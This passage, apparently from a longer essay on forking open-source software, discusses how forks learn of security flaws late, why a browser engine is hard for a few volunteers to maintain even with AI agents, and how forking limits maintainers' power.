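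The developers of a new fork might also hear about serious flaws later than others. Before publishing the details of the high-severity flaw, curl's maintainers planned to warn their paying customers and operating system distributors. PHP's developers also gave distributors the fix early. Without such early notice, a fork's developers would learn of a flaw when any attacker reading public announcements could, and would have to prepare their own release while their users were exposed.

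A browser engine would be even harder to maintain. It runs code from every website its user visits and has to keep up with changing web standards, so its developers can never stop working on it. A company may be able to pay for this work, as the makers of Bun do for their version of Zig. A few volunteers whom Ladybird had turned away probably could not keep a public browser safe for long, even with good agents, because somebody would have to judge the agents' fixes.

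Forking therefore limits what the maintainers of a small tool can impose on its users, but it limits the maintainers of software that many other programs depend on much less. It also does little for someone who wanted to become one of those maintainers. They can practise on the copy, but few others will use it, and the people who could have taught them work on the original.
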